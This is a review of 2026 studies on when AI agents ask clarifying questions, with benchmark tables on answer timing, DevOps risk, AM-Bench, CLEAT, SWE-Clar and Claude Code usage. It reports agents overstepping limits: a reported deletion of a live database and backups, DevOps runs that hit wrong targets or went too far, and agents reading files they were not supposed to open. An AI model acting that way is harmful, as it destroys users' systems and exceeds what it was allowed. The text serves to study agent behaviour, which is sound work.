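An agent may spend 30 steps building a quarterly report before learning that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how quickly an answer loses value. They took 84 of the LHAW variants, switched off the agents' ability to ask, and inserted the missing information as a message from the user. The message arrived after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the steps the same agent had needed when given the full request.

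Their reasoning is that an answer can only improve work that the agent hasn't already committed to. If C(t) is the share of the steps so far that depend on the missing information, then

value at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t))

The goal affects almost every step, so an answer about the goal was expected to lose value quickly. The location of an input affects fewer steps, and the agent may find it anyway. The table shows the share of cases in which at least one of three runs succeeded.

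| Missing information | No answer | Answer at 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Full request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, online tools | 40% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 80% |
| Input, online tools | 33% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 57% |
| Goal, code repair | 46% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 83% |
| Input, code repair | 63% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 83% |
| Constraint, code repair | 56% | 81% | 74% | 74% | 74% | 68% | 81% |

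In tasks using online tools, an answer about the goal lost most of its value between 10% and 30% of the way through, and an answer about an input had lost its value by 70%. The paper's abstract generalises this to any answer after the midpoint, which it says leaves the agent worse off than no answer, but the code-repair results contradict that claim. Even an answer 90% of the way through a code repair beat no answer by 12 to 25 points. Code is easy to change, so an agent that has edited the wrong function can usually undo the edit and run the tests again.

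Each row covers only 18 to 31 combinations of task and model, so differences of a few points mean little. On code repair, agents given an early answer about an input even did better than agents given the full request, probably by chance. Some of the code tasks needed just one step, so all five messages arrived at the same moment, which makes timing look less important than it is. The office tasks are weak evidence either way, since agents solved at most 29% of them with the full request.

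Answers about context helped early on in tasks with online tools, but that result comes from five cases. In code repair, agents did better without the context than with the full request, which suggests that this result, too, is due to chance.

Late answers also waste work. On the office tasks, the share of earlier steps that the agent wouldn't have taken with the full request rose from zero when the message came at the 10% mark to 22% when it came at the 90% mark. Some of those steps may have been useful exploration, so these shares are upper limits on the wasted work.

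When agents decided for themselves when to ask, they asked late. In 300 office sessions with the `ask_user` tool, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Pu and colleagues had recorded much higher rates on tasks from the same collection, including 79% for Sonnet, so how often a model asks depends heavily on the setup.

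### Asking about the right gap

Questions matter most when a mistake can't be undone. In 2026, an agent that the company PocketOS was using on a test system reportedly deleted the company's live database and its backups. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied such risks in DevOps, the work of running software as well as writing it. They built 69 routine jobs, such as deleting an old branch of code or silencing an alert, and wrote 32 versions of each instruction, varying how clearly it stated the action, how precisely it named the target, and how much damage a mistake could do. The agents worked in isolated copies of the systems, with permission to act without confirmation.

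| Harness and model | Runs in which the agent acted | Runs in which it asked | Runs with exactly the intended result | Runs that hit a wrong target or went too far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48% | 38% | 20% | 28% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48% | 45% | 21% | 27% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 58% | 11% | 25% | 32% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48% | 32% | 16% | 33% |
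| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 83% | 2% | 37% | 46% |

DeepSeek-v4 almost never asked questions. It produced both intended and harmful results more often than any other model, so a test that counted only completed tasks would rank it first.

Agents asked more often as the target became less clear. If an instruction mentions "the old one" and the agent sees four old branches, it can list them and ask which one the user means. But even with the vaguest targets, agents acted in most runs, and only 9% of their actions were exactly right, compared with 68% when the target had an exact name.

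Vague intent had a less regular effect. In Claude Code, the share of runs with a question rose from 30% to 63% as the intended action became less clear, then fell to 50% at the vaguest level. Ji and colleagues suggest that a very vague instruction gives the agent nothing specific to ask about. Agents acted about as often when a mistake would affect a shared or live system (64% of runs) as when it would be contained (66%), although a value-of-information calculation would give very different results for the two cases.

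Codex-5.1-mini asked questions three times as often in OpenAI's own Codex harness as in OpenCode, where it tended to stop with a plan or a dry run. Ji and colleagues conjecture that this is because Codex offers a prominent "ask the user" tool and OpenCode doesn't, but they did not test this by adding or removing the tool.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran five models in four harnesses on 48 tasks in *AM-Bench*, with seven versions of each request and 20,160 runs in total. When requests were incomplete, agents asked questions in 27% of runs in the NullClaw harness and in 9–11% in the other three, which included Codex. The average rate of asking differed more between harnesses than between models, so a developer may be able to change how often an agent asks without retraining its model.

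Nobody answered the agents' questions in AM-Bench, so the paper estimates what answers would have achieved. Whenever an agent asked a question, the paper replaces that run's result with the average result of the same model and harness on the full request. The table shows the estimates when information was entirely missing. Success means finishing the task without breaking any restriction.

| What was missing | Runs that finished the task | Successful runs | Estimated success with answers |
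|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77% | 77% | not applicable |
| The goal | 14% | 13% | 37% |
| The context | 21% | 19% | 29% |
| The constraints | 78% | 0% | 3% |

Agents without a goal usually got stuck, and many asked. Agents without the constraints had no sign that anything was missing. They finished as often as usual but broke a rule every time, for example by reading a file they weren't supposed to open. Their success rate was zero without answers and 77% with the full request, so an estimated rate of 3% when they could ask implies that they asked in only about 4% of these runs.

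The estimates are generous, because they assume that one question restores everything missing from the request. In the tasks where the request left out the constraints, agents had to obey rules they hadn't been given. An agent that asks "Is there anything I shouldn't touch?" at the start of every job would have done better on these tasks, but it would annoy users whose jobs have no unstated rules.

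### Learning when an answer will be useful

In *CLEAT*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train an agent to ask only when the answer should improve its result. For example, when choosing between two flights on the same airline, it should ask about the latest acceptable arrival time, not about favourite airlines.

CLEAT estimates this from outcomes rather than from the model's probabilities. During training, it takes one point in a conversation and lets the agent continue several times in two ways, once after asking a particular question and once without being made to ask it. The value of asking about z at point h is the difference in average results:

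g(h, z) = Q(h, z) − V(h)

The value of a question, g, is Q minus V, where Q is the average result after the question is asked and V is the average when the agent continues as it likes, which may include asking a question of its own. If the agent succeeds in seven of ten runs after the question and five of ten without it, g is 0.2. A small separate model learns to predict g. In use, it picks the question with the highest predicted g and asks it if that prediction is above zero.

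The usual measure of the value of information assumes that the listener makes the best use of the answer. CLEAT measures an answer's value to the agent being trained, which may ignore or misread it. The agent's ability to use answers changes as it learns, so the estimates must be updated. When the researchers stopped updating them early in training, scores fell by 1 to 7 points.

The researchers also replaced the estimated value with estimated information gain when choosing which questions to try out in training. The agent then did worse in all six settings they compared. In two, airline and telecoms customer service, it did worse than with no guidance. The researchers suggest that informative questions used up turns the agent needed for the work.

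With a 4-billion-parameter model, CLEAT scored higher than 13 other methods in all ten test settings. On travel planning, it succeeded 64% of the time, versus 50% for the best alternative. IN3 tests whether an agent asks about incomplete requests and goes ahead with complete ones. CLEAT judged 84% of these requests correctly, versus 66% for the untrained model and 77% for the best alternative.

Detecting that a request lacked information was easier than finding everything it lacked. On another test, CLEAT uncovered every missing point in only 35% of the requests. None of the tests involved writing software. The method also needs to rerun the same conversation many times, which works with a simulated user but not with a person.

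### The newest models and paying clients

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests recent models on 100 tasks built from real jobs on the freelancing site Upwork, each of which paid at least $4,000 for new software. The agent first questions a simulated client that knows the full requirements. A second model checks each reply for accuracy before the agent sees it. The agent must then build the software without further help.

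One copy of the agent writes the software, which must pass every test. Another copy answers questions about what the client wants, such as which cancellations qualify for a refund. Because the copies are separate, the one writing the code can't learn requirements from the questions.

| Model | Software that passed every test | Score on questions about the requirements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67% | 87.5% |
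| Claude Opus 5 | 63% | 84.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60% | 84.3% |

The weakest of the nine models passed 39%. Models that understood the requirements better also tended to deliver more working software (correlation 0.89), though stronger models are likely to be better at both. Even with GPT-6 Astra, about 0.6 requirements per task were misunderstood or incomplete, and one such mistake can fail the whole task.

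Li and colleagues had the records of the original conversations between clients and freelancers. In conversations where clients added requirements after their first request, on average 69% of the additions came in the first quarter, which supports asking early. The rest came later, when an agent in this test can no longer ask.

The clients in SWE-Clar always replied, and a checker corrected their mistakes, but real people are less helpful. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 language models playing customers with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks. The simulated customers gave more information at the start and objected less when a conversation went wrong, which could change how often the agent succeeded. *Lost in Simulation* also found simulated users more polite than people. Tests with users who answer fully and patiently may overstate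 how useful an agent's questions are and understate the burden of needless ones.

The largest body of evidence from real users is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers about 500,000 sessions with the company's own coding agent, Claude Code. On the most complex tasks, it stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. When Claude, the model behind the agent, sorted the reasons for stopping, the commonest were these:

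- to offer a choice between approaches (35%)
- to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%)
- to clarify a vague or incomplete request (13%)
- to ask for missing passwords or access (12%)
- to get approval before acting (11%)

Questions about what the user meant were thus a small part of the total. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). These interruptions are unrestricted edits, and each may mark a point where the agent should have asked. Users with about ten sessions interrupted in 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, although experienced users were also more likely to let the agent act without approving each step. They seem to have moved from checking everything in advance to watching the agent and interrupting.

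Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Its figures don't cover how long people took to answer or whether the answers improved the software.

Ji and colleagues cite another Anthropic figure, that Claude Code users approve 93% of the permission requests they see. Answers this predictable carry at most 0.37 bits of information each on average, and less if people approve requests out of habit without reading them.
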